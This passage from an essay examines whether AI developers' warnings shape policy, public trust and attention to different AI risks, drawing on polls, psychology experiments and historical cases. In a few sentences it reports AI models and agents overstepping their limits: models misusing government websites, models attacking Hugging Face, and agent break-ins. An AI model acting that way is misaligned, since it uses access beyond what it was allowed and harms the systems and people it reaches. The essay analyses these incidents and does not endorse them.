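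Early accounts of a technology's risks have rarely determined which body makes policy. More often, an existing body has decided which accounts to consider, as the FAA did when it declined to consider privacy. The biologists had more influence because they addressed the body that funded their research, and their lobbying later helped defeat Senator Kennedy's plan to give the decision to a new commission. This is good evidence that they influenced which body made the decision, but it comes from a single case in which that body already existed.

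The first account's influence is clearest in the content of later rules. The Cambridge law on recombinant DNA relied on the NIH guidelines, SB 53 relied on AI companies' safety plans, and the EU's incident reporting relied on the EU's 2021 description of AI as a product. In each case, a definition or procedure lasted because somebody had written it down in detail. The drone industry's vague code had much less influence. The advantage may therefore belong to whoever first gives officials a workable draft, even if someone else raised the alarm earlier.

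### Evidence that a frame did the work

There are too few technologies for a statistical test, so the best remaining method is process tracing, in which a researcher follows the decisions within one case and checks for the supposed cause at each step. Some evidence can rule out an explanation. For example, the dates rule out the idea that Monsanto's White House visit led to the 1986 biotechnology framework.

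Evidence supports an explanation more strongly when it would be surprising if the explanation were false. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company's account caused a clause in a law, and then finds that the clause uses the company's wording. Officials often borrow convenient language, so the chance of finding that wording might be 90 percent if the account caused the clause and still 60 percent if it did not. In that case, the finding raises the probability that the account caused the clause only to 39 percent.

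Suppose the researcher instead finds a private memo in which the drafters reject a stricter clause and give the company's account as their reason. Such memos are rare, so the chance of finding one might be 20 percent if the company caused the clause and 2 percent if it did not. Finding one would then raise the probability that the company caused the clause from 30 to 81 percent. These percentages are invented to illustrate why one good document can be stronger evidence than many matching phrases.

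The most useful records for SB 53 would be drafts from before and after legislators read the companies' policies, and notes on the alternatives they considered. If legislators had already intended to require safety plans before reading the policies, the companies influenced the details at most. If legislators dropped audits because they accepted the companies' view of the risk, rather than because they expected another veto, that would be much stronger evidence that the companies' framing influenced the bill. Historians of nuclear power have such records, including the commissioners' private arguments over whether to publish the 1965 accident estimates. These show what officials chose to tell Congress and the public, and why.

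## Whether warnings from developers win or lose public trust

Researchers learn about trust mostly by asking people, and the answers depend on whom or what they are asked about. A developer's warning could make people trust AI less but trust the company that gave the warning more. It could also persuade them that AI needs a regulator, even if they doubt that any government would regulate it well.

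*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that measured trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself separately. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies or AI more were less likely to support either. These are correlations, but they suggest that a warning could damage trust in AI and still help a developer that wants regulation.

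### Why bad news counts for more

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Slovic and colleagues had asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear plant near their homes and rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. The students rated bad news as having much more effect than good news. The only good news they rated as having a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

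Slovic thought trust was easier to lose than to gain, partly because an accident or a lie is a definite event, while nobody reports another day of safe operation. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Once they distrust a company, they avoid dealing with it or interpret whatever it does in the worst way, so they rarely see anything that would change their minds.

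Later studies found limits to the asymmetry principle. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad news affected trust more than good news. But people with firm opinions mostly interpreted events to fit those opinions, and the asymmetry was clearest among people with no strong view either way. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry also affected how they judged the news.

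A developer's warning is hard to place in this scheme because it is bad news about the technology but possibly good news about the speaker's honesty. If people hear both, the bad news should have more effect under Slovic's principle. The principle also makes concealment risky, since a company caught hiding a problem has to explain both the problem and the lie.

### Telling one's own bad news first

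Trial lawyers often reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can, a tactic called stealing thunder. In a 1993 experiment with mock juries, Kipling Williams and colleagues found that this made the defendant more credible and a guilty verdict less likely than when the prosecution revealed the same facts. Researchers have since tested the tactic on companies, doctors and politicians.

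*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish undergraduates. In the main experiment, 201 students read about Brian Wallace, a fictional politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. They rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9, averaging 3.8 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.8 when Wallace did. The average rose to 5.6 if he also explained why he was confessing, and to 5.7 if he instead explained how his team had found the problem.

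Across all six experiments, confessing had a small advantage over being exposed. The correlation was 0.13 for trustworthiness, 0.09 for credibility and 0.08 for expertise. The largest of these accounts for about 1.7 percent of the variation in people's ratings. Wallace's plain confession left him just below the midpoint of the scale, so it reduced the damage but did not make him a trusted figure.

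Stealing thunder seems to work less well when people recognise it as a tactic. *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that it worked on mock jurors even if the lawyer did not play down the damaging evidence, but less well if the opposing lawyer told jurors about the tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) similarly found that it worked for companies when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them, though it did not make the crisis seem any less severe. AI companies are in much the same position as a lawyer whose opponent exposes the tactic, because critics constantly tell the public that the companies' warnings are self-serving.

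The evidence on reputation is mixed. Lee found that stealing thunder worked better on people who already felt attached to the brand. But in *Softening the Blow* (2013), the tactic made no difference for companies with good reputations and considerably helped the others by making them seem more trustworthy. If the second result is right, AI companies could gain trust by stealing thunder. Culture may matter too. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not always work the same way.

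Most of these experiments compare confession with exposure, which makes confession look better than it might in practice, because a company that says nothing may never be caught. Suppose admitting a problem lowers trust in a company by 5 points, exposure by somebody else lowers it by 15, and a problem that stays secret doesn't lower it at all. Admitting the problem then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. Silence would do little to hide the general danger of AI, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others describe it anyway, but a failure inside a company's own laboratory is easier to hide.

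Wallace's offence was also over by the time he confessed, and in the main experiment he had returned the money. When an AI company warns of catastrophe, the catastrophe has not happened yet and the company is still working towards it. Its disclosures of particular incidents are closer to the confessions in the experiments. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. Hendrix (2026) mentions this and other intrusions by AI agents in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

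### The August 2026 dispute

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was fuelling the public's negative view of AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Baker feared this would hurt AI companies and weaken American leadership in the technology. Baker wanted Amodei to present AI more positively.

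Others had made the charge before. In March, David Sacks complained on the same podcast that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported his remark alongside an NBC News poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* that leading companies had damaged trust by comparing AI to nuclear weapons to make it seem powerful. Ng's complaint was narrower than Baker's. He objected to exaggeration but did not want companies to hide real harms such as deepfakes and biased answers.

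Amodei replied in a post on X on 15 August. He agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). In his view, ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and AI is just the latest reason. He thought most people would find an advertisement about AI curing cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

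Amodei made a fairly modest claim for candour. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as writing that, for public credibility, honesty about risks "is no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them or distracting people from them. That could be true even if warnings damage credibility, as long as silence would damage it at least as much. Baker's claim is stronger. He has to show not only that warnings frighten people, but also that the public would have been more trusting if Amodei had been more cheerful, even though journalists, scientists and rival executives would still have been talking about the dangers.

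A month later Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. He was accusing AI developers of dishonesty, which goes further than warning about their technology. The accusation may have made him look more honest than his competitors, but people who don't distinguish between AI companies could easily have come to trust all of them less.

### The airline comparison

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic reminds people of danger whenever it describes itself as the safe AI company. Airlines learned to avoid such reminders in their advertising. According to the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash.

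In the 1980s Pan Am broke with this habit and advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, thinks this finally persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe". Gioino compares Pan Am's campaign with a television advertisement for Anthropic that opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones. Sam Altman said he had thought the Anthropic advertisement was satire.

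The story is poor evidence about warnings. Pan Am was reassuring its passengers, so its experience resembles that of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose reassurances also made later failures more damaging. Nobody in the story measured trust, and a rule that helps sell tickets does not necessarily make people trust an airline more. Airlines can also leave danger out of their advertisements because other people deal with it in public. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, regulators can ground a plane, and every crew must by law explain the emergency exits before take-off. AI companies are subject to much less public investigation and regulation of this kind.

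Gioino reasonably suggests that engineers and corporate customers may see Anthropic's warnings as diligence, while most other people just find them frightening. That might help explain how a company could be both commercially successful and unpopular, but confirming it would require a survey that separated the two groups.

### Whom Americans trust to decide about AI

Anthropic (2026), one of the companies in the dispute, paid for the largest survey on the subject. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. When asked whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used, respondents put AI companies last.

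| Institution | Percent who trust it to decide about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43 |
| Federal government | 20 |
| International bodies | 20 |
| State and local government | 19 |
| AI companies | 15 |

A company has little reason to invent such an unflattering result. The sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points, but YouGov used its own online panel, and a large sample doesn't correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. The wording is a bigger problem, because someone might believe what Anthropic says about its models and still think no company should judge its own product. The question also covered AI companies as a group, so the answers can't show whether people place more trust in companies that issue warnings than in companies that don't.

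Respondents trusted the governments that Amodei wants to involve only slightly more than the companies, yet 71 percent thought the government should play a part in developing and regulating AI. People evidently can want a regulator without trusting it much. When they chose up to three measures that would best make AI serve humanity, 47 percent picked legal liability for harm and 29 percent picked independent watchdogs with real power. These choices fit Slovic's result about the citizens' board, because a board that can close a plant protects people who don't trust the plant's managers.

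Respondents also marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, at 64 percent, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). These figures include people who were only somewhat worried. Fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about its use by criminals, by terrorists or for surveillance, even though loss of control is the danger most closely associated with the leading companies' warnings.

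The companies may still be partly responsible, because they had warned about jobs too. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and reporters repeated his warning widely. People had long feared losing their work to machines, so the ranking can't show how much he added to that fear. Those who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss (54 percent) than those who never used it there (70 percent). Daily users probably hear more from AI companies than others do, so this is weak evidence against the critics, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

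### When opinion changed

Changes over time are a better test. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025.

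The jump in concern may reflect the warnings or ChatGPT itself, and Pew's figures can't separate the two. The open letter about a pause, Altman's Senate testimony and the statement on extinction all appeared between March and May 2023, which fits the critics' view, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months and read about students cheating with it. The next two years are harder for the critics to explain. Companies kept warning, and Pew's June 2025 survey began within two weeks of Amodei's prediction about office jobs, yet concern did not rise, perhaps because everyone whom a warning could worry was already worried.

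Public trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell in 2026 after two years of gains, according to Gallup polling reported by Gioino. Those gains came when AI developers' warnings were already well known, but Gallup asked about businesses in general, not just the companies that develop AI. In the same survey, nearly half of adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before.

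Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* compares a survey from late 2024 with one of 5,154 people in July 2026. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, at 46 percent, but the share of people who felt angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent. Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent. Both parties heard the same warnings from executives, so the warnings alone are unlikely to explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. A more likely reason is that President Trump, who took office between the surveys, has strongly supported the industry.

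### What the autumn polls asked

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which most Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The percentages vary widely, partly because the polls asked different questions.

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59 | 64 | 54 |
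| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? (stop or slow down) | 55 | 68 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety? | 77 | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64 | 76 | 54 |
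| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71 | 82 | 59 |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled people about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between polls of this size. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and described a slowdown as a way to check their safety, which gives people a reason to agree. CBS asked only about speed. Quinnipiac's 77 percent is therefore partly an effect of its wording, which readers can't see when the figure is quoted alone.

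Fox and *The Economist* both polled registered voters and asked more similar questions. If their polls are comparable, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose 12 points between January and October (18 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans). During those months, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea, and Democrats campaigned on the issue. Differences in pollster and wording could also explain some of the rise.

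None of these poll questions measures trust in developers. A person who says AI is moving too fast agrees with what Amodei wrote in September, but that may be because they believed him or because they think his company is reckless. The polls show that the public is receptive to the call for a slowdown, but the results would look much the same whether the warnings had won trust or lost it.

### Incidents, data centres and older distrust

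Many Americans have complaints about AI that have little to do with anything an executive said. Gallup found in May 2026 that 71 percent would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent who would oppose a nuclear power plant. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, lists higher electricity bills, noise and lost tax revenue among the reasons. Demand for memory chips has also helped push up the price of some laptops and tablets by as much as 25 percent.

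But Platformer attributes much of the opposition to data centres to fear about jobs, which the executives' predictions may well have increased. Some of that fear also reflects what has happened in the job market. A team led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year.

Under Slovic's principle, events like the security incidents should hurt trust most. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and incidents at other companies followed, along with a fall in technology shares and scandals about industry leaders. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) calls all of this a "trust collapse". In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. However, AI was already unpopular in the NBC and Gallup polls from the spring, before the attack, so the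 incidents can explain only what changed afterwards. They may also have made earlier warnings more believable, in which case the incidents and the warnings are not separate causes.

Amodei is right that distrust is older than AI. According to Pew, the share of Americans who trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77 percent in 1964 to around 20 percent in recent years. Trust in technology companies fell much later. The share of Americans who told Pew that these companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019. That drop came after the arguments about election interference and Cambridge Analytica, and well before the statement on extinction. Long-standing distrust might explain why people were suspicious of AI companies from the start, but it can't explain why they became angrier between 2024 and 2026.

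International comparisons don't show whether warnings win or lose trust either. According to Ng's article, the public relations firm Edelman found that 49 percent of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17 percent embraced it, compared with 10 percent and 54 percent in China. This gap fits the critics' view, since Americans have heard more warnings from their own companies, but it also fits Amodei's, since Americans trust their institutions less. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

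### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An experiment could separate these causes by giving people the same warning from different speakers. The closest one so far concerns AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist, about either how AI could save energy or how much it uses. The fifth group read nothing.

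On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read no text rated AI's environmental effect at about 9 on average. Positive texts raised this rating by about 21 points, and negative texts lowered it by 29. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference about refrigerators.

The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points, although they dealt only with energy. The positive texts did not significantly change those expectations. The drop is the best experimental support for Baker's complaint, since it suggests a warning about one danger can make AI as a whole look worse. But the negative texts discussed AI in general, while the positive ones were mostly about heating and cooling buildings, which may explain why only the negative effect spread. The researchers also measured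 opinions right after people read the texts, and effects of this kind often fade within weeks.

Neither speaker had built the technology or stood to profit from it, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to developers. People might believe a developer more because it is speaking against its own product, or less because they suspect a sales pitch. A better test would give several groups the same warning but attribute it to a different source in each, such as an AI company, an independent scientist or a government agency. Another group would read that the company said nothing until a journalist revealed the danger. Researchers would measure trust in AI, in the company and in regulators, and measure it again a month later.

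Such an experiment would need only about 230 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, if the company's candour had the same effect on its trustworthiness as the politician's confession did (a correlation of 0.13). Some participants should also hear a critic call the warning a bid for regulatory capture, because many Americans now hear Amodei's warnings described that way.

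## Which risks get attention and which are left out

A warning about one danger of AI can change how people think about its other dangers, whether or not they trust the company that gave the warning. It can draw attention away from the other dangers (displacement) or raise concern about them too (addition). In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, texts about AI's energy use had an effect like addition.

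Either effect could occur in public opinion, news coverage, research funding or law, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the others. For example, a person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

### Whether people run out of worry

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an old one. Others expect worry to spread from one subject to the next. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both hypotheses and calls the evidence mixed.

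The pandemic was a good test of whether a new worry displaces older ones, because it gave nearly everyone a new fear at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic. Some people may have kept caring about the climate while reading and talking about it less.

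### The charge of distraction

Many critics of the AI companies say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, American tobacco executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead point to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

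The argument relies on a change in what officials said. American and European government documents on AI from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

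This is good evidence that the companies' language reached a powerful official quickly, but weaker evidence of a strategy. Kayser-Bril suspects that the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause was part of the same effort. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and it also warned about propaganda and lost jobs.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps: politicians are concentrating on future dangers, talk of extinction is the reason, and their new focus takes attention away from present harms. It finds these claims largely unsupported and notes that attention to present harms has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. Von der Leyen's speech supports only the early steps, and the final AI Act still had its rules for high-risk uses.

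### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives displace public concern about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

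Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause a harm or to become capable of causing it. The researchers realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows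 how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
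| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would probably look significant at the usual 5 percent level.

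If concern about existential risk displaced concern about immediate harms, ratings of immediate harm would fall. They fell only in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not repeat it, and its margin of error was about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of immediate harm as well.

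In the third experiment, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. Still, the paper's title is stronger than its results justify. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of news.

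### Which warnings move people to act

People can be concerned about a risk without acting on it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, measured willingness to act on AI risks in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored the messages relative to one another, not by the percentage of readers who would act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

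*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar test with 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

Social Change Lab had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a charitable grants website, it promised to advise AI safety campaigners, many of whom talk about extinction. It also acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment may not get people to campaign.

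Three years after the statement on extinction, the British public was still very worried about AI's other dangers. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs. Job loss also outranked AI "going rogue" in Anthropic's American survey. Extinction risk moves so few people to act that it seems unlikely to draw attention away from risks that do.

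Critics could instead use the trial to argue that extinction is a convenient danger for a company to talk about if it wants to look responsible without provoking public demands for regulation. But a warning that leaves most of the public unmoved can still persuade legislators. A three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures.

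### What the news covered

A warning about AI can also fade from the news without the companies doing anything. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a Georgetown University study, searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then used lists of key phrases to look for four frames in those articles: a race between countries or companies, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 of them, or 2.6 percent, used any of these frames. Many of the rest were plain business reporting.

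The killer robots frame presents weapons that choose their own targets as a threat that governments should control or ban. Its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the race frame and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames, with 96 uses compared with 728 for the race frame. AI executives signed the statement on extinction only in 2023, so it can't have caused this decline.

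The count of articles about killer robots may include some about machines escaping human control instead of weapons, because the search phrases included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". These articles mentioned Elon Musk, who was warning about both, more than anyone else.

Coverage of other harms was also changing before the executives spoke. *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data* (Nguyen, 2023) examined articles from 2010 to 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. About 20 percent of the AI articles referred to biased data, 20 percent to surveillance, 17 percent to cybersecurity and 8 percent to misinformation. References to these risks grew over most of the period and began to fall in 2020. Anyone comparing coverage in 2019 and 2023 might therefore blame the extinction warnings for a decline that started three years before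 them.

Extinction became a prominent concern in 2023, at least in Britain. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) analysed 240 British articles from March to December 2023 about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Misinformation and the threat to humanity were the two main concerns. But nearly 64 percent of the articles used words that presented the technology as revolutionary, so the companies' promotional message was widespread too. The sample included only articles with a term such as "generative AI" in the headline or opening, so it left out many stories that named only ChatGPT.

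Extinction gets much less attention in a wider sample. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks mentioned by news outlets in six regions. The table shows the percentage of articles in two of those regions that mentioned each kind of risk.

| Kind of risk | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| Cognitive | 14.1 | 16.0 |
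| Content safety | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Existential | 6.7 | 9.0 |

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that journalists stressed tangible harms to society, including misuse and misinformation, more than academic papers on AI risk did. Extinction took up little space in the news, though it may still have displaced other subjects. However, these counts treat a front-page story and a short item on an inside page as equal, while politicians probably give more weight to the front-page story.

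### Money and legislators' time

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every risk highly without rating another lower, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend that money on another. A few officials may also change their priorities while average opinion stays the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

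Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether warnings about one risk had displaced a legislature's attention to others. Suppose a committee holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, eight of them about present harms. Executives then warn of extinction, and the next year the committee holds 30 hearings, of which 15 are about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but the number has nearly doubled. The warnings displaced attention to present harms only if the committee would otherwise have held more than 15 hearings on them.

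Joy Buolamwini, who had tested face-analysis programs for bias, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts money and legislators' attention from present harms. Grants to her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, did not shrink that year. The Ford Foundation had awarded it a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021, and in August 2023 awarded it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. This funding is limited evidence against her argument, because foundations often plan grants months ahead and these ones were already interested in the subject.

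The critics have better evidence in government funding. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are closer to the companies' warnings than to Buolamwini's. But the government also wanted to present AI as a source of growth and a matter of national security, so the companies' warnings may not have caused the change.

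Governments have addressed both catastrophic risks from AI and its more everyday harms, to varying degrees. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. At the AI safety summit that Britain hosted the next month, three of the four discussions about risks concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle harms such as bias. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, and in the same session passed a law on companion chatbots, which worry many parents.

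The European Union is the closest example of fear of extinction drawing attention away from present harms. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but in 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. People who face biased software will wait longer for protection than under the AI Act's original schedule. Lobbying over costs explains the delay more simply than fear of extinction does. The Commission cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on companies, and the same amendment addressed a present harm by banning apps that make fake nude pictures.

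### What each first account left out

A first account can also leave out a risk that has not yet received any attention. To trace the omission to the first speaker, an analyst needs evidence that the speaker could have raised the risk and that leaving it out affected what others did. The table applies this test to one U.S. omission for each technology.

| Technology | Risk named first | Risk left out at first | Traceable to the first speaker? |
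|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents, described as very unlikely | Harm to fish from warm water | Mostly no: the law let the Commission regulate only radiation |
| Recombinant DNA | Escape of altered bacteria from laboratories | Biological weapons and changes to human genes | Yes: the organisers kept them off Asilomar's agenda |
| GM crops | Allergens, toxins and environmental harm | Ownership of crops and effects on farmers | Partly: Monsanto lobbied for the narrow framework, but the White House issued it |
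| Drones | Surveillance by police | Spying through foreign-made drones | No: the concern grew with Chinese sales and tension with China |
| Social media | Sexual predators | Compulsive use by teenagers | Mostly no: the products behind the complaint hardly existed |
| Frontier AI | Extinction and other catastrophes | Break-ins by AI agents that fall short of a catastrophe | Partly: SB 53 shares the companies' focus, but legislators set the threshold |

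Kayser-Bril says the nuclear industry always minimised its risks, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it withheld its 1965 accident study. The evidence linking the Commission to that omission comes from its own records and is stronger than the evidence for any other case in the table except Asilomar.

In both cases, the people who gave the first account also controlled something critics needed. The Commission held the only new estimate, and the Asilomar organisers decided what the meeting would discuss. Nobody had such control over drone surveillance, which anyone could describe. AI companies control information about what happens inside their laboratories, so outsiders often learn of a failure there only if the company reports it.
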